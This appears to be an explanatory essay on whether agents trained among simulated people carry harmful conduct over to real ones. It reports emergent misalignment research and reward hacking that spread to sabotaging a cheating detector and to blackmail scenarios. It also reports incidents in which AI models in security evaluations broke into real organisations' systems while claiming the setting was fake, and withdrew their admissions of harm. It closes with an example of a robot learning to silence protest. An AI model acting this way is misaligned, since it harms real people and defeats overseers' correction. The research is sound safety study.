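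Each agent in Gigaflow maximises its own reward. It is rewarded for making progress and reaching its destination, and penalised for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, with an extra penalty at high speed. The same network controls both cars and pedestrians, but when it controls a car, the update counts only the car's reward. The pedestrian's penalty trains the network to be more careful when it controls a pedestrian.

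The agents' patience also comes partly from the design. Agents receive a small penalty for each moment of driving, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues remove it while an agent stands still, which makes the agent more willing to wait. They also limit red lights to ten seconds. In this kind of training, later rewards count for less than earlier ones, so a long enough wait could make running the light worthwhile. A long wait for someone who crosses slowly could likewise make it worthwhile not to yield.

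The designers tried to prevent agents from relying on one another's good behaviour. Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. The others cannot tell which agents these are, so they have to leave a safety margin around every agent. Agents also differ in how heavily their reward penalises collisions, running red lights and discomfort, so some drive far more aggressively than others.

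Each agent receives its own reward settings as an input, so a designer can change its driving style without retraining it. The same network drives carefully or carelessly depending on its collision penalty, which is good evidence about why the agents avoid collisions. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with collision penalties spread evenly between 0 and 1. Pairs in which both vehicles had a penalty below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. Nearly half of all collisions involved at least one vehicle with a penalty that low, though only about 19 per cent of pairs should contain one.

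### At the crosswalk

Sisask and colleagues also tested whether their policy gives way to pedestrians. In training, pedestrians crossed the road on fixed paths and never reacted to traffic. The reward had no term for yielding to them. The policy received only their size, position and movement, without a label, because the team's real-world sensors don't distinguish pedestrians from other objects. It might have identified them from this information.

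Sisask and colleagues placed a pedestrian at the roadside, waiting to use a crosswalk, in 64 scenarios. The policy stopped for her in 39 per cent of them. When she was already walking in the same scenarios, it stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14 per cent, drove behind her in 71 per cent and cut in front of her in 15 per cent. They count both stopping and driving behind her as yielding, which gives 85 per cent.

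Driving behind a moving pedestrian avoids a collision and usually takes less time than stopping. Collision avoidance is also a simpler explanation than courtesy for the policy's stops for waiting pedestrians, although these stops look more courteous. In training, a pedestrian at the side of the road may have been about to walk into it, and one on a fixed path would not stop for a car, so slowing down would help avoid a crash. The policy was also running with every penalty at its training maximum, so these results are for its most cautious setting.

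Some vehicles avoided the penalty for running red lights by driving through the oncoming lane, because the simulator checked only for crossing a line in their own lane. The simulated drivers also developed their own rules of priority. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one behind a stop line on a side road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. Copies of one network can negotiate this way safely, but human drivers would expect the car on the side road to wait.

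Sisask and colleagues list several failures of the policy, including relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found a related weakness when it tested self-play drivers among copies of themselves and among cars that follow a standard formula. The drivers' rates of at-fault collisions differed between the two settings, even after 100 billion training steps. This is the nearest evidence for the worry about crowds that always give way, but it concerns cars, and self-play traffic doesn't always yield. The same study credits Gigaflow's mix of cautious and aggressive agents with producing more robust drivers.

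### A little human driving

One response is to keep self-play but pull the policy towards recorded human behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) does this with a reward for acting as a model of human drivers would, because drivers that only maximise reward may be unpredictable and unable to coordinate safely with people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses between 30 minutes and 3 hours of recorded driving. Some of its results, measured in traffic that follows a standard formula, are:

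| Maps used in self-play | Human driving data | At-fault collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 28.9% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3 hours | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | None | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | None | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | None | 3.8% |

Half an hour of human driving data helped considerably when the policy had few maps to practise on, and three hours helped less. Practising on a wider range of maps reduced collisions much further without any human data. To avoid crashes, a self-play driver may need varied practice more than human examples.

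Human examples could still teach a policy courtesy, which a collision penalty does not. Drivers sometimes stop for a person who would otherwise have waited safely on the pavement, and a policy trained to stay close to their behaviour might do the same even though stopping brings it no benefit. Collision rates cannot show whether this happens, because no collision occurs whether the car stops or drives past.

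## Does conduct toward simulated people carry over to real ones?

Developers train agents in simulation because they expect the behaviour to carry over to the real world. It often does, so a habit of driving at people could carry over too. The policy that Goff and colleagues trained in a world model later steered real cars, and the one that Wang and colleagues trained among replayed pedestrians worked on a real robot.

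No published experiment appears to have rewarded an agent for mistreating generated people and then observed how it treated real ones, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have trained language models to misbehave in one narrow way and measured how far the misbehaviour spread. In 2026, several models being tested acted against real organisations and people. Studies of violent video games offer a more distant comparison.

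### Carry-over and separation

According to the *carry-over hypothesis*, real people will trigger the habits that an agent learned with realistic simulated people. The station robot receives camera frames, which don't show whether the woman with the suitcase is real. If she produces nearly the same activity in the robot's network as her generated counterpart did, the network will output the same command. More realistic generated people would make this more likely.

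According to the *separation hypothesis*, a capable agent learns that different rules hold in simulation. It might recognise a generated world from its instructions or from flaws such as garbled letters on a sign, and act differently there than in the real world.

A simple formula covers both:

P(drives at her) = P(generated | frames) × a + P(real | frames) × b

Here a is how often the robot drives at people when it judges the scene to be generated, and b is how often it does so when it judges the scene to be real. The two are equal if conduct carries over fully. If conduct is separate, they differ, and how often the robot drives at people depends on its estimate of whether the scene is real.

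Suppose a robot drives at people 90 per cent of the time when it takes the hall for a generated one (a) and 1 per cent of the time when it takes the hall for the real one (b). If it always recognises the real hall, it drives at people there 1 per cent of the time. If it mistakes the real hall for a generated one 5 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.45 per cent, and the mistake accounts for more than four-fifths of those cases. A robot that makes the opposite mistake, taking a generated person for a real one, loses a few seconds.

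Separation also requires the agent to have learned a second rule for real people. A robot that has trained only in generated worlds has never received a reward in the real one, so its training gives it no reason to have a separate, gentler way of driving. It would have to learn the gentler rule from practice on real streets, or get it from text that a language model learned from before it controlled anything. An agent built on a language model, such as SIMA 2, is therefore a better candidate for separation than a small network that learned crowd navigation from scratch. An agent could also separate some of its conduct and carry over the rest, by refusing to hit real people but passing them as closely as it passed the generated ones.

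### How narrow misconduct spreads

Misconduct that a language model learns in one setting can spread to very different ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and did not mention the flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. About 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or deceptive in ways its developers did not intend. The researchers called this spread *emergent misalignment*.

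They also trained models on the same insecure code, but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models stayed close to normal on the standard questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount the proposed explanation in *Conditional misalignment*, which is that someone who writes insecure code for a class need not have bad intentions. The models apparently took on the character that the code implied, and the classroom request implied a harmless one.

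Misalignment from narrow training also spreads unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. So the damage depends partly on what the model learned in earlier training.

These models copied examples of bad conduct, whereas the station robot would learn its conduct by trial and error, because that conduct scored well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this second route in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began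 to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research, although the training rewarded none of this. In one test, it tried 12 per cent of the time to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating.

The team then added a line to the training instructions that presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated on over 99 per cent of tasks, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The drop fits the classroom result, since a model that cheats with permission is doing what it was asked to do.

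Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both effects with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions would fail and the model could score only by cheating. Runs that learned to cheat were cheating almost every time by the end of 24 training steps. They then averaged ten measures of misconduct into a score from 0 to 1. In one scenario, the model can blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. In another, it can frame a colleague to expand its own role.

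The five runs where models cheated without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. But Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) that found no measurable benefit from permission.

Jose and Stastny then tried giving the model permission to cheat before the reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating when asked to judge it. After the reinforcement learning, however, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating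 and misconduct that the training was meant to break.

A developer might similarly teach a robot's language model that generated people cannot be hurt and that driving at them doesn't matter. If the result for cheating also holds here, the robot could correctly explain the difference between generated and real people and still drive at people in a real station out of habit.

None of these experiments tests conduct toward real people, though. The colleague whom the model frames exists only in invented emails. The misconduct spread from one artificial setting to another, which supports part of the carry-over hypothesis but not the most important step, from simulated people to real ones.

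### Where a model draws the line

Permission given during training resembles separation, because the model can learn that the conduct belongs to a particular situation. Dubiński and colleagues found that models often identify that situation by superficial cues.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model's answers to ordinary questions looked normal. None of its replies were misaligned when a user wrote that they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the message mentioned a fishing trip instead. For a question about how to make a quick buck, the rate rose from zero to 4.3 per cent when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

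The same pattern appeared with insecure code. The cue was an instruction to write the answer inside Python code or, in the classroom version, a note that the answer was for a class.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
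| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1% |

The classroom effect differs between models and was almost absent in GPT-4o. The last row still gives reason to doubt that bad conduct can be kept inside a permitted exercise, because the permission itself became the cue for wider misconduct.

An instruction can trigger trained behavior even when it means the opposite of the instruction used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction, but some did so at substantial rates when instructed never to adopt an unexpected character. Rates varied widely between training runs. If a robot's training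 worlds all came with a note that the people were simulated, a note in the real station saying that the people were *not* simulated might conceivably trigger the conduct it learned toward simulated people.

Reinforcement learning may confine misconduct to the training context more cleanly than training on someone else's examples, because the model learns from its own attempts. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to write false answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers. Instructions that only resembled the training instruction no longer triggered misconduct. The exact training instruction still did, in 11.6 per cent of answers, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the examples. The same approach helped a DeepSeek model substantially but did not help one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

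*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, two small Qwen models cheated on nearly every task when their instructions contained a hint that encouraged it. Without the hint, they almost never cheated. This result concerns only cheating, and a model that stops cheating could still behave worse in other ways.

So separation does occur in language models. But a model can only separate cases by features that distinguished its training examples, and whether anyone could get hurt was never one of them. A robot might tell simulated stations from real ones by the lighting or the wording of its instructions. It could then mistake a freshly cleaned, evenly lit real hall for a simulated one.

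### From answers to movements

Only one of these lines of research has moved towards agents that see. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3, a small Google model that takes in images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it general questions, some about unrelated pictures and some in text alone. An automated judge scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average score was 70.7 with pictures and 41.2 with text alone, while the original model had scored 1.4 with pictures.

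Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests can underestimate the damage to such models. The questions with pictures also looked more like the training data, so the gap may partly be another effect of cues. Training on 10 per cent harmful examples reportedly raised the score to 39.12, but the paper gives the same number for a different experiment with fewer trainable weights, so one of them may be an error.

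Despite the word "agents" in the title, the model only answered questions. It is uncertain whether the same spread would occur in a robot that moves among people.

A language model learns from text that associates hiding flaws in code with dishonest, malicious people. A network trained only to turn camera frames into steering commands learns no such association. Training it to drive at simulated people would probably not make it deceitful, because it has no concept of deceit. It could still drive at real people, since this simpler form of carry-over doesn't require any concept of character.

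Whether a robot built on a language model carries its conduct over to real people depends a lot on how the network classifies what it is doing. Text about video games describes countless players running over pedestrians, and nobody concludes that these players are murderers. If the network treats the generated station as a game, driving at people there may be as harmless as writing insecure code for a class. The more the station looks like security camera footage, the less likely the network is to treat it as a game. Developers want realism because it helps skills transfer, so the most useful training worlds may also transfer the worst conduct.

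The measurements also differ, because these studies scored sentences rather than actions. A robot could answer every question about passenger safety correctly and still drive unsafely. *Encoded but Not in Control* showed that a robot policy's network can represent a distinction without acting on it.

A model stronger than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which date from 2024, should be better at noticing that a scene is generated. It would also have more ways to argue that a real scene is generated, so greater capability might make a model either better or worse at telling the two apart.

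### Real people taken for part of the exercise

In 2026, models in cybersecurity tests treated real systems as part of an exercise. Anthropic told several Claude models that they had no internet access, but the machines were online by mistake, and the models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In separate tests with deliberate internet access, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

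It is hard to establish whether the models believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), stated that they did and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a longer assessment, Anthropic (2026) concluded that it should not have made such a strong claim based on the models' written reasoning.

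The models described their situations differently. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, but later recognised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it usually continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated its targets as part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated.

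The last two cases widen the problem, since a station robot might know that the passengers are real people and still mistake them for volunteers in a test. It would then apply the test's rules to people who had not agreed to take part.

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that it was dealing with real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement about roughly 1 per cent. It also became less candid about possible harm. Researchers paused the recording and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It said they might in about 88 per cent of its answers shortly after the point where it had settled on its plan, and in about 15 per cent a few hundred steps later.

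This suggests that the model reached its conclusion partly because of its plan. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, though it found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Adding signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention that possibility, but had no clear effect on what it did. Telling the model explicitly that it was dealing with the live internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22 per cent of those re-runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

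Anthropic then recreated the situation in an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had stated that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 usually called the whole environment fake, but in 24 per cent of its harmful runs it accepted that the computer systems were real and took the people and other parties it met for bots or actors.

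This finding is the most relevant to generated people, because the models did harm only where they had described the setting, or those in it, as unreal. The setting was a simulation, so the models that said so were right. The finding is still weak evidence that this belief caused the harm, because the belief may have removed a restraint, or the models may have adopted it to justify what they were already going to do.

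AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the evidence from its own case as mixed so far. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or to what extent they believed the situation was a fictional test. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces a diagram from the technical report in which the agent seems to have mistaken a real project for part of its task.

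These incidents show how the separation between an exercise and the real world can fail, because the models applied the exercise's rules outside it. They do not show that the models learned to mistreat simulated people and then carried the habit over to real ones.

Heavy training in generated worlds could make a robot more likely to mistake a real station for a generated one. Suppose that 9,999 out of every 10,000 stations the robot has seen were generated. In a real station, it then notices something that is 1,000 times more likely in a real station than in a generated one, such as perfectly legible small print on a poster. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the station is generated fall from 9,999 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the robot still concludes, with about 91 per cent confidence, that no real people are there. That reasoning would be sound for a station drawn at random from its training,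 but after deployment every station is real.

The robot may also fail to avoid the woman when it still thinks she might be real. In the earlier example, driving on had a 50 per cent chance of contact, a contact carried a 20-second penalty and the detour added 3 seconds. If the robot counts only contacts with real people and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she is real, the expected penalty for driving on is 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 seconds, so it drives on. The penalty for a contact would have to exceed 120 seconds before the robot took the detour. Mythos 5 behaved somewhat like this when it admitted some chance of real harm. When asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent of cases, and in 56 per cent it withdrew the admission.

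A robot that treats generated people as carefully as real ones avoids this danger. If a and b are both 1 per cent, it makes no difference which kind of hall the robot thinks it is in.

### Cruel masters and violent games

Immanuel Kant thought we have no direct duties to animals, but that cruelty to them is wrong because it hardens a person toward other people. In his lectures on ethics, he considers a man who shoots a faithful dog once it is too old to work. In Kant's view, the man breaks no duty to the dog but damages the kindness he owes to humanity. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argues that cruelty dulls our sympathy with suffering and so weakens a natural disposition that helps us treat one another well.

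Researchers have studied a version of this question using violent video games, in which the victims are simulated. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, combined 28 longitudinal samples totalling about 21,000 young people. The correlation between playing aggressive games and aggressive behaviour was 0.059, which corresponds to about 0.3 per cent of the differences between individuals.

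Other psychologists take the effect more seriously. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* cites longitudinal studies in which habitual play predicts later aggression even after controlling for players' initial aggression. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) tested people before and after a long period of violent gameplay. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* lists this study among those without significant effects. It also lists several meta-analyses that did find effects, but describes the typical effect as not large.

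A small effect on players is weak evidence that the effect on robots would also be small. Players bring human social instincts to the game, know that it is a game, and have friends and relatives outside it who object to being pushed around. For a robot trained only in generated worlds, the simulated crowd may be its entire experience of people.

Kant's mechanism also works only if the agent has sympathy that can be dulled. A robot trained from scratch has none, so driving at generated people cannot harden it and would be the only conduct it had learned. A robot built on a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about how people should treat one another, and emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can disturb what a model has learned this way.

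## Can the generated world itself teach regard for people?

A robot trained from scratch starts without sympathy, but it might learn something like it from the simulated people it practises with. Children learn early that other children avoid playing with a bully. A designer can try to teach the station robot in a similar way by keeping its reward the same (1 point for reaching the platform, minus 0.02 for each second) and changing the simulation's dynamics so that how the robot treats people affects it later.

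Reinforcement learning trains the robot to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₙ is the reward n steps from now, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. No term in this sum represents the woman with the suitcase, so new dynamics can protect her only by making the robot's later rewards depend on how it treated her. Researchers have built some of what this would require, though usually for other purposes.

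### People who react

*Making the World React Realistically* (2026) uses the term *traffic-reactive* for driving world models in which other drivers respond to the trained car, which replayed traffic cannot do.

One way to build a reactive model is to predict the reactions before drawing them. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a network the recent frames and the car's planned path. The network predicts each surrounding road user's position and velocity throughout the clip, and a video generator uses these predictions to draw the scene. During training, the predicted movements are corrected against recorded tracks, so the model learns from where road users went as well as how the street looked.

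In blind comparisons with five other models, viewers preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96.0 per cent of 623 pairs. When the team stopped the model from predicting reactions separately, errors in other road users' paths grew by about a tenth, but one standard measure of image quality improved slightly. Realistic pictures are therefore a poor sign that the people in them react properly.

A driving planner trained on real data plus ReactDrive's videos scored 85.1 on the planning benchmark NAVSIM, compared with 83.8 for real data alone. But the planner learned by imitating paths supplied with the videos, so it was never penalized for how other road users reacted. NAVSIM doesn't penalize it for this either, because the benchmark's traffic doesn't react to the planner's car.

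When Wang and colleagues change the car's path, their model shows fewer collisions than its rivals, which they also count as a success. The lower number could equally be a fault, because survivorship bias may lead the model to predict that others give way more often than they really would. The model also predicts only one reaction for each combination of scene and planned path, which would let an agent learn exactly who gives way.

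Reactive traffic also has to handle drivers unlike those in its training data, because an agent drives strangely while it is learning. *AutoWorld* (2026) tested this by letting separate planners control one car. The planners collided with AutoWorld's traffic about a third as often as with a rival model's, but the collision rates were still above 10 per cent.

Training among reactive traffic seems to make driving safer. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports up to 27.0 per cent fewer collisions on one driving dataset and 79.5 per cent fewer on a denser one. The baseline was *open-loop* training, in which a model's predictions never affect what it sees next. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice at recovering from mistakes rather than from other drivers' reactions.

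Generated pedestrians are less reliable. *PEDRA* (2025) found that video models could produce surprisingly plausible crowd scenes, including one in which people boarded a train after it arrived and opened its doors. But figures also merged, vanished halfway along their path or walked through one another. A generated pedestrian who doesn't react to other pedestrians is unlikely to react sensibly to a robot.

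### Injuries that last

In a real station, a woman with a broken wrist still has it ten minutes later. In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 9,600 videos from 23 video world models and found that the models tend to freeze whatever leaves the picture. The models had more trouble with changes in place than with changes of position. An injury is a change in place, so it may be especially hard to preserve, although Lu and colleagues did not test injuries.

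A model's memory can undo damage. *From Pixels to States* (2026) gives the example of a player who demolishes a building and later returns to it. If the model relies on stored frames from before the demolition, it may restore the intact building. Similarly, if a robot knocked a woman down and looked away, she could be back on her feet when it looked again, and the robot would learn that people recover when it isn't looking at them.

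The usual remedy is to store the facts outside the video model. *Programmable World Model* (2026) and *Oneira* (2026) both keep an explicit record of the world, let a small engine update it, and use the video model to draw the result. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *State World Models*, describe a version whose record can also hold characters' attitudes. It works as follows:

1. A coding agent writes the rules of the world, each with a condition and an effect, and fixes them before play begins.
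2. When the user acts, a program applies the rules to the record and settles the outcome before any video exists.
3. The program turns the outcome into an instruction for the video model and adds a rough three-dimensional preview of the scene.
4. A vision-language model watches the finished clip and can add visible details to the record, but it can't overturn the outcome.

For the station, a designer might write a rule that responds to any collision above walking pace by recording a broken wrist, halving the woman's walking speed and making her hostile to the robot.

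Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 50 pairs of cases. The cases in each pair share a first image and an action but differ in a hidden fact, such as whether the player has the key to a chest. The best of eleven video models generated the correct ending for both cases in 32 per cent of pairs when given only the rule. MiniMax-H3, which also scored 32 per cent with the rule alone, reached 64 per cent when the prompt stated the required ending and 92 per cent with the full system.

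Under a stricter count, which also required that neither clip show the wrong ending, stating the ending succeeded in only 4 per cent of pairs, compared with 90 per cent for the full system. Without the full system, a clip might show the woman both falling and staying on her feet.

These tests cover one action at a time, and none measures whether an injury lasts. The system also generates a whole clip for each action, which is too slow for a robot that steers several times a second.

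Even a perfectly preserved injury would affect the robot's training only if it affected the robot's reward. A woman lying on the ground delays the robot only if she blocks its route to platform 4, so the robot could learn to knock people sideways.

### Witnesses and grudges

Other people in the station could respond to what the robot does. A bystander might block its way, or a guard might hold it for questioning. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), the Gemini model that plans events in Genie 4 revises its plan immediately if the user steps in. A designer could presumably instruct it to send a guard whenever the robot knocks someone over. Google DeepMind's page on Genie 4 describes no such experiment, and Genie 4's strict safety guardrails might block some of the scenes.

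Characters voiced by language models are the best-developed tools for simulating people who hold a grudge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each character in *Generative Agents* has a written record, from which it retrieves recent, important and relevant entries when it has to act. From time to time, it also draws general conclusions from these entries. A passenger built this way could record that the robot pushed her, retrieve that entry when the robot asks her to press the lift button, and refuse. She might also conclude that station robots can't be trusted and refuse to help the others.

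Connecting such a memory to a body is harder. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a survey of research on these characters, found physical action in 19 papers, almost all based on Minecraft. In 33 papers, the characters receive a text summary of part of their surroundings, so they cannot remember a shove if the summary leaves it out.

*Orchestrated Reality* (2026) describes a shared record that a player, a character's language model or a trained policy can act on in approved ways. A passenger's refusal could then appear in the dialogue and also keep the lift closed. The system was designed around a single human player, and using it with several characters or for reinforcement learning remains future work.

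### What a refusal is worth

Suppose that shoving the woman aside saves the robot 3 units of reward now, but she later refuses help that would have been worth 10. If the robot needs the help n steps later and γ is 0.9, restraint pays only if

10 × 0.9ⁿ > 3

Her help is worth 3.14 now if the robot needs it after 11 steps, and 2.82 if after 12. So the robot benefits from restraint only if it needs her help within 11 steps.

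| Situation | Steps until the help is needed | Present value of the lost help | Choice that earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the robot pushed her | 5 | 5.90 | Restraint |
| She knows the robot pushed her | 11 | 3.14 | Restraint |
| She knows the robot pushed her | 12 | 2.82 | Shove |
| There is a 50 per cent chance that she knows | 5 | 2.95 | Shove |
| She never finds out | 5 | 0 | Shove |
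| She has no help to give | Any | 0 | Shove |

At four decisions a second, 11 steps take less than three seconds. A higher discount factor would help, but it is part of the training objective, not the world. With γ at 0.99, restraint is the better choice for delays of up to 119 steps, or about half a minute. With γ at 0.999, the limit is 1,203 steps, or about five minutes. The world would then have to preserve the simulated person's grudge for that long, which is longer than Genie 4 reportedly keeps a scene consistent.

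Robert Axelrod described the same condition for cooperation in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Reciprocity can keep self-interested players cooperating if they are likely enough to meet again and care enough about what happens then. It is therefore less likely to sustain cooperation between strangers in a station, who seldom meet again.

The table doesn't include how badly the woman is hurt. The robot makes the same choice whether she would suffer a bruise or a broken hip, as long as both lead to the same refusal. A worse injury could even mean a smaller loss for the robot, for example if she is too badly hurt to warn other passengers about it.

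The designer could close these gaps with a guard who detects every shove and always delays the robot by more than the shove saves. Shoving would then always lose the robot time, whatever the woman knew or could offer. But this guard has the same effect as a penalty for shoving. The designer has already decided that shoving is bad and uses lost time to enforce that decision.

Dynamics can therefore make considerate conduct pay, but the reward decides whether harm matters in itself.

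### Varied reactions and the worst plausible outcome

A designer can also vary how people react. The simplest way would be to give each person a different level of patience, attention and memory at the start of each attempt, and keep these settings in the hidden record. The robot then couldn't assume that everyone would step aside.

The video model may be able to generate reactions that seldom appear in ordinary sampling. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search the model's possible outputs for serious but plausible outcomes. Many video models start from random noise and turn it into a video step by step. If the scene and the robot's actions are fixed, the starting noise determines what happens, such as whether the woman steps aside.

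StressDream adjusts the noise in a loop:

1. The world model generates a film from random noise.
2. A vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about the film, such as whether any coffee beans spilled. The score is log p(yes) − log p(no).
3. The program changes the noise slightly to raise the score. It penalises noise whose statistics no longer resemble those of random noise, because such noise tends to produce implausible films.
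4. The loop repeats 10 or 20 times.

The aim is to choose the action whose worst plausible outcome is least bad:

best action = argmin over actions of [ max over plausible noise of badness(film) ]

Seo and colleagues first checked whether StressDream produced failures that couldn't happen. They used a simulated car whose steering was reversed at random 20 per cent of the time, so they could calculate which trips might end in failure. StressDream found most of the possible failures and produced few impossible ones. It produced many more impossible ones without the penalty for unusual noise.

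The main results come from a robot arm doing six tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks or putting an open bag of coffee beans into a container. Given the starting images and actions from 100 failed attempts, the world model showed a failure in 54 per cent of cases without steering and 94 per cent with it. This percentage is the method's *recall*, the share of real failures it detects.

The team then used the method to improve a policy. For each of 40 successful demonstrations per task, they steered the world model towards failure. If this produced a plausible failure, they counted the demonstration a tenth as much in training, because its success might have been luck. The policy's success rate was 71 per cent, up from 39 per cent when all demonstrations counted equally.

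None of these tests measures regard for people. The failures are spilled beans, fallen blocks and misplaced utensils, and no person is at risk.

The team's driving experiments come closer, but they examined collisions with other vehicles rather than people. They used Vista, which had left out most collisions in the Wisconsin tests. Even with steering, the base version could not produce collisions. In the one published example, the other vehicle disappeared as the car approached it. A version further trained on accident videos showed the collision.

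StressDream can therefore find only outcomes that the world model already treats as possible. If the station model has learned that people almost never fall when a robot hits them, the method could find the rare film in which the woman falls, but it can't do so if the model has never learned what such a fall looks like.

The search also depends on someone deciding which outcome is bad. Seo and colleagues had to ask whether the beans had spilled, and a station designer would have to ask whether the woman had fallen. Choosing either question requires a judgement about harm that the dynamics don't supply.

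A robot trained on the worst plausible outcome of every action might also become too cautious to cross a crowded hall, like the early crowd robots that froze. Current world models take several minutes to generate each video, so the method is better suited to selecting training examples than to live interaction.

### Real people at the controls

A figure controlled by a human player has goals, a memory and a temper that nobody needs to program. Multiplayer world models could let a robot in training interact with such figures by taking the place of one player. In *WorldCast* (2026), each player's computer generates its own view in real time and shares the player's position with the others, so every view can include everyone. *MultiGen* (2026) runs at about 20 frames a second with one high-end graphics processor per player. *Solaris* (2026) generates several players' views of a Minecraft world.

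The robot and the woman's player would have to see the same events. Otherwise, the robot might see itself knock her down while her player sees it drive past. According to *MultiWorldBench* (2026), earlier evaluations did not directly check whether one player's changes appear consistently to the others. The computers' shared record would also have to store injuries separately, because positions alone can't show that a wrist is broken.

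Players don't behave quite like real passengers. A player feels no pain when her character falls, and she may run at the robot to see what happens. In Puig and colleagues' tidying experiment, participants also adapted to the robot, which made it look more cooperative than it was.

Human players are also too scarce for most of the training. A million encounters of 20 seconds each would take more than 5,500 hours of players' time. Developers could instead record fewer encounters and train figures to imitate the players, as Carroll and colleagues did for *Overcooked*.

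### When the robot learns to silence people

If the robot loses reward when people protest, it can avoid the loss by not hurting them or by preventing the protest. Suppose shoving the woman still saves the robot 3 units, but a guard comes whenever she cries out, and the robot then loses 10. The robot can instead wait for a loud announcement that drowns out her cry. It loses 1 unit by waiting, so it comes out 2 units ahead when it shoves her.

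| Choice | Total |
|---|---|
| Wait for her to pass | 0 |
| Shove her at once | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| Shove her during an announcement | 3 − 1 = 2 |

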